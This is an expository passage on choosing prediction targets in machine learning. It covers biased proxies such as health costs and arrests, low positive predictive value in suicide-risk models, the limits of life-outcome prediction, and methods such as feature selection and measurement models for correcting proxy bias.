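Some targets record only what a person once decided. If a firm trains a model on which applicants it hired, the model learns to imitate the firm's recruiters. A high score on the test data then means that the model reproduces their decisions accurately, whether or not those decisions were good. Guerdan and colleagues treat human ratings as proxies for whatever the raters were trying to assess, so any systematic error in the ratings is measurement error.

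Knee X-rays show how much such a target can leave out. Radiologists grade the severity of osteoarthritis on a standard scale, but Black, poorer and less educated patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, such as from stress, or from knee damage that the scale misses. A model trained to predict the grades could not tell these explanations apart, because it would learn to ignore any damage the scale misses.

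Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes the work of a team, including Stanford computer scientists, that trained a model on a different target: how much pain the patient reported, predicted from the X-ray. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black patients and others, while the model's predictions accounted for 43%. Results were similar for lower-income and less educated patients. The team checked this on 1,295 patients whom they had set aside before any analysis. They also found that models trained without minority patients did worse than models trained on equally large but more diverse groups.

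Reported pain is also an imperfect target, since it can vary with mood and medication. An X-ray doesn't show mood or medication, so the model's score can be a better guide to the condition of the knee than the reports it was trained on, as with the noisy survey answers in the therapy example. But an X-ray may also reveal other things, such as body weight, so the 43% may not all be joint damage that radiologists missed. The team also didn't test whether patients would do better if surgeons used the new score to decide who gets a knee replacement.

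### Why an uneven mismatch does more harm

A mismatch that is the same for everyone may do no harm. If every patient had cost $1,801 less than their illness would suggest, the model would have ranked them in the same order, and the top 3% would have been the same people. But the shortfall was concentrated among Black patients, so it moved them down the list. As a result, Black patients were sicker than White patients at the same cut-off for predicted cost, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8.

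Mhasawade and colleagues define the problem with a fairness criterion called *sufficiency*. A score satisfies it if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. With A for the group, the criterion for the intended outcome is

E[Y* | f(X), A = a] = E[Y* | f(X), A = b]

An evaluator who has no data on the intended outcome, Y*, can only run the test on the proxy, Y. If Y already differs between equally needy members of the two groups, the test gives different results for Y and Y*. By the researchers' statistical definition, a proxy is biased if even the best possible prediction of it, made with full knowledge of each person's group, fails the test for Y*. Under some further assumptions, a model that passes the test on a biased proxy must fail it on Y*. The health-cost model roughly fit this pattern, since members of the two groups with equal scores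 had equal costs but different levels of illness.

An attempt to make a model fairer can backfire if the model predicts the wrong target. Mhasawade and colleagues first trained a model to predict cost without using race, on synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to match the structure of the original records. At the 55th percentile of predicted cost, White patients had higher costs than Black patients, but Black patients had more chronic conditions. An evaluator who trusted cost as a measure of need would conclude that the model overrated Black patients. Adding race as a feature made costs at that percentile equal but widened the gap in chronic conditions, because the model had learned that Black patients cost less and lowered their scores.

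The researchers could see the damage only because the data included chronic conditions, which they treated as an unbiased second proxy. If they had measured only cost, the change would have looked like an improvement.

### Does a flawed proxy still beat unaided judgement?

A hospital could defend the cost model by arguing that its records contain cost but not need, and that a ranking by predicted cost may find more sick patients than busy doctors do. Obermeyer and colleagues' data allow a partial test of this defence because they show which patients the programme enrolled (1.3% of the sample). The researchers simulated giving the same number of places to the patients each model ranked highest.

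| How patients get a place | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of those enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 2.9% | 3.3% | 19.2% |
| Highest predicted cost | 10.0% | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| Worst predicted health | 6.7% | 7.6% | 29.2% |

Enrolling patients by lottery would have reached about 1.3% of the chronic conditions. The existing enrolment process reached 3.3%, and ranking patients by predicted cost reached 4.7%, which gives some support to using cost as the target. But the same records also contained diagnoses, so a model could predict health instead, and ranking patients by its predictions reached 7.6%. The cost model's improvement over the lottery was slightly more than half the health model's. The cost model would also have enrolled a smaller share of Black patients than the existing process.

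The comparison favours the health model somewhat, because that model was trained to predict chronic conditions. It also doesn't test the doctors' unaided judgement, since they had seen the cost-based scores, and some patients were ineligible for administrative reasons, such as living in a nursing home. In another simulation, the researchers kept the actual enrolment rate at each level of the score but picked patients at random within each level. These patients had 3.4% of the chronic conditions, about the same as those actually enrolled. By this measure, the doctors' choices among patients with similar scores were no better than chance, although the doctors may have been looking for something else, such as willingness to take part.

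The size of the model's advantage also depends on the column used to measure it. The cost model did more than three times as well as actual enrolment when judged by cost (10.0% against 2.9%), but about 1.4 times as well when judged by illness. Scoring both on the proxy favours the model, which learned to predict it, over doctors, who were trying to do something else. Guerdan and colleagues note that research on combining human and machine decisions typically scores both this way, using whatever labels the data already contain.

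The claim that a proxy is the best available target is stronger in criminal justice. Surveys of self-reported offences avoid the distortions of policing, but they mainly cover young people in a few places. Fogliato and colleagues advise caution about extending their findings to older offenders or other areas. As an alternative, they suggest a narrower target, such as a specific type of crime, so that differences in arrest rates between offences matter less. A court that has only re-arrest data can still use a score for the risk of re-arrest, but it can't assume that defendants from Memphis and Nashville with the same score are equally likely to re-offend.

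## What happens when the right target is predicted poorly?

A hospital that wants to prevent suicides can train a model to predict suicide itself, rather than a loose proxy like the cost of care, because death records show which former patients died by suicide. But suicide is hard to predict because it is rare even among people at high risk. When an outcome is rare, a model with respectable sensitivity and specificity can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

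Suppose a model scores 10,000 people who have just left a psychiatric hospital, 50 of whom (0.5%) will die by suicide within a year. The model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Will die by suicide | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 995 | 1,035 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,955 | 8,965 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 1,035 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 3.9%. The model wrongly flags only one in ten people who will not die by suicide, but there are 9,950 of them, so false alarms outnumber the 50 real cases by about twenty to one.

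The same result follows from the *positive likelihood ratio*, written LR+, which is the sensitivity divided by the share of negative cases that the model flags by mistake:

LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.80 / 0.10 = 8

A flag multiplies the odds of the outcome by the likelihood ratio, which is 8 here. The odds are 1 to 199 before the model runs and 8 to 199 after a flag, which gives a positive predictive value of 8/207, or 3.9%. For flags to be right half the time, the ratio would have to reach 199, and at a sensitivity of 80% that takes a specificity of 99.6%. Finding the ten missed cases would help much less, because even a sensitivity of 100% would raise the positive predictive value only to 4.8%.

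A flagged person is still nearly eight times as likely as the average patient to die by suicide, so the score is informative. Whether a hospital should act on it depends on the consequences of a false alarm.

### Suicide and self-harm

Real models tend to catch fewer cases than this imaginary one. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Their pooled results for cohort studies, which follow a group of people and count who has the outcome, were:

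| Outcome | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Hospital-treated self-harm | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Either | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |

The models gave a low-risk label to more than half of the people who later died by suicide or harmed themselves. Spittal and colleagues worry that the label falsely reassures staff and distracts them from basic care.

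The same model can look strong or weak depending on the measure. In one American study in the review, the 5% of mental-health patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days, but only 0.3% of the flags were followed by a suicide in that period.

Some published figures look far better because of how the researchers built their sample. A *case-control* study compares people who had the outcome with people who did not, often in equal numbers. In one such study of 600 children in emergency departments, 47% had harmed themselves, and 90% of the model's flags were right. At the 2.1% base rate that Spittal and colleagues estimated from cohort studies, only 18% of the flags would be right with the same sensitivity and specificity. Case-control studies of self-harm also had a higher pooled AUC than cohort studies (0.93 against 0.80). The AUC doesn't depend on the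 base rate, so the gap may arise because the comparison groups were unusually easy to tell apart from the cases.

*Can machine learning predict non-suicidal self-injury?* (Wen, Luo and Wang, 2026) reviewed 12 studies of a related outcome and found a pooled AUC of 0.83 for models that combine several simpler ones. This is close to the cohort figures for self-harm, but a model with an AUC of this size can still have a very low positive predictive value.

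Clinical guidelines in several countries already advised against risk scores because the older questionnaires predicted poorly. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends that after an episode of self-harm, a mental health professional should assess what the patient needs, whatever the patient's score. In the United States, the Preventive Services Task Force doesn't advise family doctors to screen their patients for suicide risk. The US Joint Commission, however, recommends screening everyone over 12 in behavioural health services for suicidal thoughts. Spittal and colleagues found the new models no more accurate than the questionnaires and saw no reason to change the guidelines. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, so the models may be even less accurate than reported.

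### The Fragile Families Challenge

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because common outcomes such as school grades can be just as hard to predict. Grades were one of six targets in the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. The others included eviction, a layoff, a child's perseverance and material hardship, such as going hungry or struggling to pay bills.

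The data came from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, which included extra families with unmarried parents. Researchers had surveyed parents, carers and teachers and tested the children several times between birth and age 9. This gave competitors 12,942 features for predicting outcomes at age 15. According to *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023), competitors could see the outcomes of 2,121 of the 4,242 families. The organisers used another 530 families to give feedback during the contest and kept the remaining 1,591 for the final test.

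They scored entries by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the training-data average for everyone scores 0. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that hundreds of researchers took part and that all 160 final models, one per team, predicted poorly. The best R² for grades was 0.19. The other outcomes were no easier to predict, and *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports best scores of around 0.2. The winners only modestly outperformed a linear regression on four variables that a subject expert had picked.

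A model with an R² of 0.19 can still help a school target tutoring better than by chance. For a well-calibrated model, R² is the square of the correlation between prediction and outcome, so the best model for grades had a correlation of about 0.44. A school that tutored the tenth of children with the lowest predicted grades would reach children whose grades averaged 0.77 standard deviations below the mean, by the earlier formula for limited places. That average would be 1.755 below the mean with perfect predictions, and at the mean with a lottery. But the school could not tell any one family much about how their child would do.

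Most other outcomes in the same study were also predicted poorly, which suggests that the six were not just an unlucky choice. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) covers 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were far more predictable, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (R² of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

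Complex methods predicted only slightly better than simple ones. Cantrell and colleagues compared each winning model with a regression on a single, automatically selected feature, and the median improvement in R² was 0.01. The improvement for height was 0.29, but the simple model did as well as the winner once the researchers added one more feature, the child's height percentile at age 9. Liu and colleagues point to other social predictions in which a single variable, or facts about a neighbourhood or school district alone, predicted nearly as well as a complex model.

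### Millions of records and a language model

*Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data in a Data Challenge* (2024) lists several possible explanations for the Challenge's poor results. Scientists may understand child development less well than they thought, such outcomes may be inherently unpredictable, or a few thousand families may be too few for machine learning. A competition in the Netherlands tested the sample-size explanation with some of the most detailed population records in the world.

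*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 147 participants who used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Their models were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, which is high only if both are high.

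| | Population registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data with known outcomes | about 4 million | 987 |
| Base rate | 15% | 22% |
| Sensitivity of the best model | 64% | 66% |
| Positive predictive value of the best model | 55% | 91% |
| F1 of the best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| F1 of a regression on basic demographic facts | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The difference in base rates exaggerates the survey's lead. When the organisers matched the base rates, the survey model's F1 dropped to 0.63. It still made smaller errors than the register model when both predicted the same people, even though it was trained on a tiny fraction as many cases. The survey model had an advantage because the survey asked people whether and when they intended to have children, which no register did. A regression on those intentions alone reached an F1 of 0.64, and only 38% of the survey entries beat it.

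Two teams tried newer methods on the registers. One trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on sequences of life events. The other turned people's records into text and fine-tuned a large language model on them. Both scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of an established method based on decision trees. The teams submitted these entries in 2024, and language models have improved greatly since. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, fine-tuned a model with 24 billion parameters on survey histories written out as text, hoping its general knowledge would make up for the small samples in such studies. Better models can extract more from a record, but they can't recover an unrecorded fact unless something else in the record reveals it.

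### Four causes of poor prediction

Lundberg and colleagues divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The term E[Var(Y | X)] is the *irreducible error*, the spread of outcomes among people with identical features. No algorithm can remove it, although a team can shrink it by changing the features or the target. The remaining term is the *learning error*, the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for people with those features.

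Too little data causes learning error. Missing features, noisy labels and outcomes that are still undecided cause irreducible error. A test score combines both kinds of error, so a team needs separate checks to find out which cause matters most.

| Cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Retrain the model on larger and larger samples | Performance is still rising at the full sample size |
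| Missing features | Add a new source of information about the same people | Performance rises although the sample has not grown |
| Noisy labels | Measure the same outcome twice | The two measurements often disagree |
| Outcome not yet determined | Make the prediction closer to the outcome | Performance rises as the gap shortens |

In the Dutch competition, the best register model had 4 million cases but improved little beyond about 100,000. Performance can also level off because a method is too crude to use more data, so Sivak and colleagues compared methods as well. Very different models reached similar scores and failed on many of the same people. All five of the best register models missed the same 21% of those who had a child.

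The Fragile Families data leave more room for learning error. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who cuts the features to 1,000 and allows only pairs of them to interact, which would still leave 500,500 parameters to estimate from 2,121 families. New features can make predictions worse because, although they reduce the irreducible error, they add parameters to estimate from the same number of cases.

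The team can also test for missing features by removing one and retraining the model. When Sivak and colleagues retrained two of the survey models without people's intentions to have children, performance dropped substantially, so nothing else in the survey could replace them. A register model for the same outcome lacks that information. The researchers also added the register model's predictions to the survey model as a feature, which raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68. Part of that gain came from the registers' larger sample, so it doesn't measure the effect of missing features alone.

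When nobody knows which feature is missing, a team can interview the people whose outcomes the model predicted worst. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the American study, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. A girl they call Lola had average grades of 3.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the model predicted 3.04. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school, and her grandparents had provided health insurance and an address in a better school's area. The survey had not recorded this help. Another girl, Hennessey, averaged 1.25 against a predicted 2.71. When asked how close she was to her mother, she had ticked "not very close", the lowest answer available, but her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The answer options were too coarse to separate her from children with milder troubles.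 The interviews did not reveal a short list of extra questions that would have improved predictions for most children.

Noise in the labels limits the score of even a perfect model, as the noise correction showed, and we can estimate that limit from a second measurement. Suppose two clinicians each rate the distress of the same students, and their ratings contain independent random errors of equal size that the features can't predict. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is then the highest R² we can expect from any model on either set. If the correlation is 0.36, a model with an R² of 0.30 is close to the best possible.

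Averaging several measurements cancels some of the noise. Cantrell and colleagues found a median R² of 0.06 for outcomes that combined several survey answers and 0.02 for the others. The difference is in the expected direction but small, so noise in single answers probably explains only a little of the poor performance. Sepsis labels have a different problem, because there is no universally accepted standard for deciding who has the condition, as *Efficient sepsis detection using deep learning and residual convolutional networks* notes. Researchers therefore rely on diagnostic tools and insurance claims that they know to be imperfect.

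Some outcomes depend on events that have not happened yet. Bella, one of the girls in the interviews, dropped out of school after her father died, which happened after the survey had collected its last features. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) suggests that the six-year delay may have made the Challenge's outcomes inherently unpredictable. A boy called Charles did well at an online school until he moved his desk to the basement, where he played video games. His grades that term averaged 1.75, compared with a predicted 3.15, and recovered after his mother found out.

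How to classify Charles's case depends on the intended outcome. If the school wants to know his grades in that particular term, no model could have predicted the move to the basement when he was 9. If it wants to know how well he does at school in general, his grades from one bad term are a noisy label, and averaging his grades over several years would help.

Sivak and colleagues estimated how much chance alone limits the prediction of births. They simulated people whose age, partner and intentions were fully known and who always acted on those intentions. Chance determined in which month a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. A model with every relevant feature predicted births in the simulated survey with an F1 of only 0.86 to 0.94, depending on how many births were attributed to failed contraception. The best model on the real survey scored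 0.76. The simulated upper limit is probably too high, because the simulation left out chance in jobs, health and relationships. The gap between 0.76 and that limit therefore reflects both missing information and chance that wasn't simulated, and nobody has yet separated the two.

### How far ahead to warn of sepsis

Waiting often makes an outcome easier to predict, but the prediction may then come too late to be useful. In the sepsis example from Guo and colleagues, a team that predicts 3 hours ahead instead of 12 improves performance but makes the prediction less relevant.

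Sepsis predictions tend to be more accurate closer to onset. The model in *Development and Validation of Deep-Learning-Based Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Prediction System* had an AUC of 0.79 for early prediction of sepsis and 0.93 at onset. Older bedside scores also improved closer to onset. The model in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction of Sepsis Onset* had an AUC of 0.74 three hours before onset, when four standard bedside scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.59, close to guessing. The two models' figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different patients.

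A hospital can work out how much accuracy it should give up for an earlier warning. Suppose one model catches 40 of every 100 sepsis cases 12 hours ahead, another catches 80 of them 3 hours ahead, and both raise the same number of false alarms. The 12-hour model is the better choice only if its warning does more than twice as much good per patient as a 3-hour warning.

The time frame can also change the base rate (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2021, *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, cited by Guo and colleagues). Suppose 5% of cases are positive under one time frame and 0.5% under another. A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would have a positive predictive value of 30% under the first and 3.9% under the second. Developers who compare two time frames by positive predictive value alone may therefore be measuring the base rate more than how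 well the model predicts.

A shorter time frame does not always make flags more reliable, because fewer people self-harm within it. Spittal and colleagues put the risk of self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital at 6.5% over a year but 2.1% over four weeks. With a likelihood ratio of 20, well above what the pooled models achieved, 58% of flags would be correct over the year and 30% over the four weeks. Four-week predictions would need a likelihood ratio of about 65 to match the yearly figure.

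Similarly, an alert is more likely to count as correct if evaluators wait longer and include more kinds of event. In *sepsis prediction for the general ward setting*, 20.9% of patients had a sepsis-related event within 24 hours of crossing the alert threshold. When the researchers counted any sepsis-related treatment or outcome within 48 hours, the positive predictive value was 29.1%. The 48-hour figure is less useful to a nurse deciding how soon to act on an alert.

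All of these lead times depend on the recorded onset time of sepsis, which is uncertain. In the study with the three-hour AUC of 0.74, there were 44 cases of sepsis that began in hospital. The model detected 32 of them before the expert physician's estimate of onset, and about half of the 44 at least 48 hours before doctors confirmed sepsis. Some of those patients may already have been septic when the model flagged them. If so, the model detected existing sepsis that doctors had missed, which is useful but different from predicting sepsis two days in advance.

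## Can a better prediction of the proxy be a worse prediction of the real outcome?

Adding a feature to a model can improve its prediction of the proxy and worsen its prediction of the intended outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that this can happen when the proxy differs systematically from the intended outcome. Teams usually look for more features when a model predicts its target poorly, and some give the algorithm every feature they have, expecting it to use what helps and ignore the rest. Given enough data, this "kitchen sink" approach works for predicting the proxy, but it can fail for the intended outcome.

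### A rule for leaving a feature out

Let X be the features a model already uses and Z one or more features that the team might add. The theorem compares a simple model with a complex one. Each is the best possible prediction of the proxy Y from its own features:

- simple: f₁ = E[Y | X]
- complex: f₂ = E[Y | X, Z]

The difference between their squared errors on the intended outcome Y* is

E[(f₂ − Y*)²] − E[(f₁ − Y*)²] = G − 2C

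Here G, the gain on the proxy, is the amount by which adding Z reduces the squared error in predicting Y. C is the average of Cov(f₂, Y* | X). C is positive if, among people with the same X, those with higher complex scores tend to have higher values of the intended outcome.

The proof has three steps:

1. Expand both squares. The Y*² terms cancel, which leaves (E[f₂²] − E[f₁²]) − 2(E[f₂Y*] − E[f₁Y*]).
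2. Among people with the same X, the average of f₂ is f₁. The first bracket is therefore the average variance of f₂ within such groups. That variance is the part of the variation in Y that Z newly explains, which is G.
3. For the same reason, the second bracket is the average covariance of f₂ and Y* within such groups, which is C.

Adding Z reduces the error on the intended outcome only if C is more than half of G. G can't be negative, so if C is zero or negative and Z changes the predictions at all, the complex model is worse. Its scores vary more from person to person, but the extra variation isn't positively correlated with the intended outcome. If the simple score was positively correlated with Y*, adding Z therefore lowers that correlation, and a programme with limited places will choose people less well.

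Suppose a single feature enters the complex model as a constant times Z. The theorem then implies that the team should leave the feature out if, given the other features, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the intended outcome in the other. The constant has the same sign as the feature's correlation with the proxy, so C is negative when the two correlations have opposite signs. The same applies if the feature has no correlation with the intended outcome given the other features.

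Collecting more training data doesn't solve this problem, because the theorem compares models that have no estimation error. In the Fragile Families Challenge, by contrast, extra features could hurt because there were too few families to estimate their effects.

### Past arrests and neighbourhood

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a small artificial model of policing. Each person has a level of offending and a number of arrests in two periods, and lives in a neighbourhood with more or less police enforcement. All five variables have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Four numbers connect them:

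- α: the direct effect of neighbourhood enforcement on arrests
- β: the effect of neighbourhood on offending
- γ: the effect of offending on arrests
- δ: the persistence of offending from one period to the next, apart from any effect of neighbourhood

A court wants to predict a person's future offending from their past arrests and neighbourhood. It has outcome data only on arrests, so it uses future arrests as the proxy target.

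Suppose that neighbourhood has no effect on offending (β = 0) and that α, γ and δ are all 0.4. Past arrests then correlate at α² + γ²δ = 0.224 with future arrests and at γδ = 0.16 with future offending. Neighbourhood correlates at 0.4 with future arrests and at 0 with future offending. The best prediction of future arrests from both features is 0.076 × past arrests + 0.370 × neighbourhood.

| Features in the model | Correlation with future arrests | Correlation with future offending |
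|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The second model looks nearly twice as good in testing but is almost useless for the court's purpose. Its squared error on future offending is 1.14, worse than the first model's 0.98 and the 1 from predicting the average for everyone. If a crime-prevention programme selected the highest-scoring tenth of people, their future offending would be 0.28 standard deviations above average under the first model and 0.05 under the second. By the product rule, the second model should have been better, because the proxy's relevance stayed the same while performance in testing rose.

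Neighbourhood does harm here, beyond adding noise, because it changes what an arrest record means. Suppose people in two areas commit an average of 12 offences a year, and police make an arrest for half of the offences in the first area and a quarter in the second. A person with four arrests has probably committed about 8 offences in the first area, or 16 in the second. If people's offending tends to move halfway back to the average, we can expect the first person to have 10 offences and 5 arrests next year, and the second to have 14 offences and 3.5 arrests. Among people with the same record, those in the heavily policed area therefore have more future arrests but fewer future offences.

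Statisticians call a variable with two causes, such as past arrests, a *collider*. Among cases with the same value of the collider, more of one cause implies less of the other, even if the two are unrelated in the population.

### The same records can support opposite choices

To apply the sign rule, developers usually have to assume how the feature relates to the intended outcome. In the policing model, much can depend on that assumption. Suppose now that neighbourhood does affect offending, with β = 0.5, and that its direct effect on arrests is only α = 0.2. Neighbourhood still has a total correlation of α + βγ = 0.4 with arrests, but half of it now comes from differences in offending. The court's data on neighbourhoods and arrests would look the same in both cases.

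| | Policing explains all of the neighbourhood difference in arrests | Policing explains half, offending the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with future arrests, before and after adding neighbourhood | 0.22 → 0.41 | 0.22 → 0.41 |
| Correlation with future offending, before and after adding neighbourhood | 0.16 → 0.03 | 0.36 → 0.52 |

The court should leave neighbourhood out in the first case and include it in the second, but it can't determine which case it is in from arrest data, however much it has. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite evidence that enforcement affects the records. In Seattle, the concentration of police resources led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did. Another study measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that the number of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after allowing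 for how much people sped. Both findings support a positive α, but they don't show that β is zero.

The sign rule also misses some harmful features. If β rises from zero while the other three numbers stay at 0.4, the two correlations have opposite signs only until β reaches about 0.09, but adding neighbourhood still increases the squared error on offending until β reaches about 0.38. Up to that point, C is less than half of G.

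### Felony cases and health costs

The researchers then trained two models to predict re-arrest, using 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model used age and the number of past arrests, and the complex one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district.

Nobody knows which of these people went on to offend, so the researchers simulated it. They gave each person a probability of offending based on age, past arrests and whether the person was in a heavily policed district. A number ρ sets how much being in such a district raises or lowers the probability for people of the same age and record. In the simulation, a 30-year-old with one past arrest has a 31% chance of offending outside a heavily policed district. Inside one, the chance is 14% if ρ is −1 and 55% if ρ is 1.

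The simple model had the higher AUC for simulated offending when ρ was negative, and the complex model did when ρ was sufficiently positive. The exercise can't settle whether a court should use neighbourhood, because the answer depends on a value the researchers chose. But it shows what a court would have to believe to justify either choice.

The second case study used the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released after their audit of the health-cost model, and it needed no simulated outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future cost. One used all 150 predictors, including demographics and past costs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The researchers then took the patients each model ranked highest and counted how many had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

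The smaller model found more of these high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients at every programme size. Past costs help to predict future costs partly because both reflect how easily a patient gets care. The smaller model didn't use past costs, so it had to rely on patients' illnesses.

A health system with data on chronic diseases would do better to predict those diseases directly, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Removing features is more useful when no better target is available, but then developers also lack the data that confirmed the benefit here. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest using a sample with the true outcome measured, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to compare two sets of features. If no such sample is available, they recommend simulating the outcome under a range of plausible assumptions and being wary of features with no direct connection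 to the risk.

### When more features do help

The conflict disappears if the proxy differs from the intended outcome only by independent noise, such as the effect of mood on students' survey answers. C then equals G, so the change in error on the intended outcome is G − 2G = −G. Any reduction in error on the proxy therefore reduces error on the intended outcome by the same amount.

Extra features can also help when the errors are in the features rather than the target. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied the ten-year risk of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. A family history of the disease raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no difference among Black participants, probably because their family histories were recorded less reliably.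 A model without race as a feature underestimated the risk for Black participants.

Adding race raised the Black share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%, in a sample that was 69.1% Black. The AUC for Black participants rose only from 0.608 to 0.611, so the model still ranked individuals poorly. When Mhasawade and colleagues added race to a model of health costs, Black patients' scores fell, because costs understated their illness. Zink and colleagues' result held under other definitions of the cancer outcome, but they warn that adding race may not help when the target is biased. Always including race or always excluding it would therefore be wrong in one of these two cases.

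### Choosing features from a rubric

The theorem gives the conditions under which a feature does harm, but not a way to find such features among hundreds. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026) propose including only features that experts consider relevant.

The researchers tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the intended outcome. They then created a biased proxy by adding b points, on average, to men's scores and subtracting b from women's, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5.

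One set of models used *text embeddings*, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document. The embeddings had no field for gender, but a model could still infer it from them with an AUC of 0.996. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender from the applications, the AUC was still 0.81. The models could therefore learn the bias. When b was 2.5, almost no women were among the top 20% of applicants.

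The alternative was a rubric that the researchers drew up with admissions staff. Its 396 measures included grades in particular courses, years of work experience and the strength of recommendation letters, and a language model scored every application on each measure. Models that used the embeddings, alone or with the rubric, predicted the biased scores more accurately than models that used only the rubric. But the rubric-only models predicted the original scores most accurately, and the applicants they ranked highest had the best original scores at every level of bias.

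The test favours the rubric, because admissions staff helped to write the rubric and admissions officers' scores served as the truth. Anything outside the rubric was therefore unlikely to add much information about that truth, so C is close to zero, and in that case the theorem guarantees that extra features do harm. A rubric that missed something important would do worse. Islev and colleagues also acknowledge that biased scores can distort the weights on legitimate features. If women do more public service, a proxy biased against women may lead the model to give public service too little weight.

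*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) similarly found that label bias harmed fairness more when the features strongly revealed group membership, and that removing such features could reduce the harm. However, it measured fairness between groups, not accuracy on the intended outcome.

### Modelling the error instead

Leaving out neighbourhood also discards information. A court that knew how much each neighbourhood's policing raised arrests could use neighbourhood to correct the arrest record. Four arrests would then suggest less offending where policing is heavy than where it is light. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) proposes a *measurement model* that makes this kind of correction. The model includes the intended outcome as an unknown quantity for each person, and its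 equations describe how that outcome and the features produce the proxy. The analyst also supplies *priors*, which specify how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is before the data are taken into account.

In the artificial policing example, the measurement model predicted offending better than both the simple and the complex model at every value of β, and about as well as a regression trained on offending itself. Its errors were unrelated to neighbourhood, whereas the simple and complex models made systematic errors for people in more or less heavily policed areas.

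But the researchers built much of the correct answer into the model. They used the correct equations, centred the priors for β and γ on the true values with a standard deviation of 0.1, and assumed that they knew how much offending varied. These priors matter because the total α + βγ can be estimated from arrest data but its parts can't, as in the two cases with identical records. When the researchers set β or γ wrongly, predictions got worse, and a wrong β brought back the systematic errors by neighbourhood. Mikhaeil and colleagues accept that nobody can measure the true crime rate well enough to determine these values.

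The second example, diabetes, has better outside information. Diagnosis is an imperfect proxy for the disease because an estimated 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If 14% of both groups had diabetes, 9.9% of uninsured people and 11.8% of insured people would have a diagnosis on record. A model that predicts diagnosis and uses insurance status as an input will assign uninsured people a lower risk.

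The measurement model instead assumes that uninsured people need more severe symptoms before they get a diagnosis. The researchers used published rates of undiagnosed disease to set the size of this difference, and assumed that nobody is diagnosed by mistake. They tested the predictions against blood-sugar measurements from a national health survey. Regressions trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes, and including insurance status as a predictor worsened the error for uninsured people. The measurement model's predicted risks closely matched the actual rates in both groups.

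It was much less impressive at classifying individuals. Its accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 85.8% for both regressions. At a base rate of 14%, a model that flagged nobody would be right about 86% of the time. The main benefit was a fairer estimate of risk for uninsured people, which matters if a clinic offers blood tests to everyone above a fixed level of risk.

The correction worked because other researchers had already used blood tests to find out how many cases doctors miss. An analyst without such a figure can still run the measurement model under several assumptions and see how much the predictions change. In the policing example they would change a lot, and the court would at least know that it can't decide from its arrest data whether to use neighbourhood as a predictor.

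## How do developers choose between a relevant target and a predictable one?

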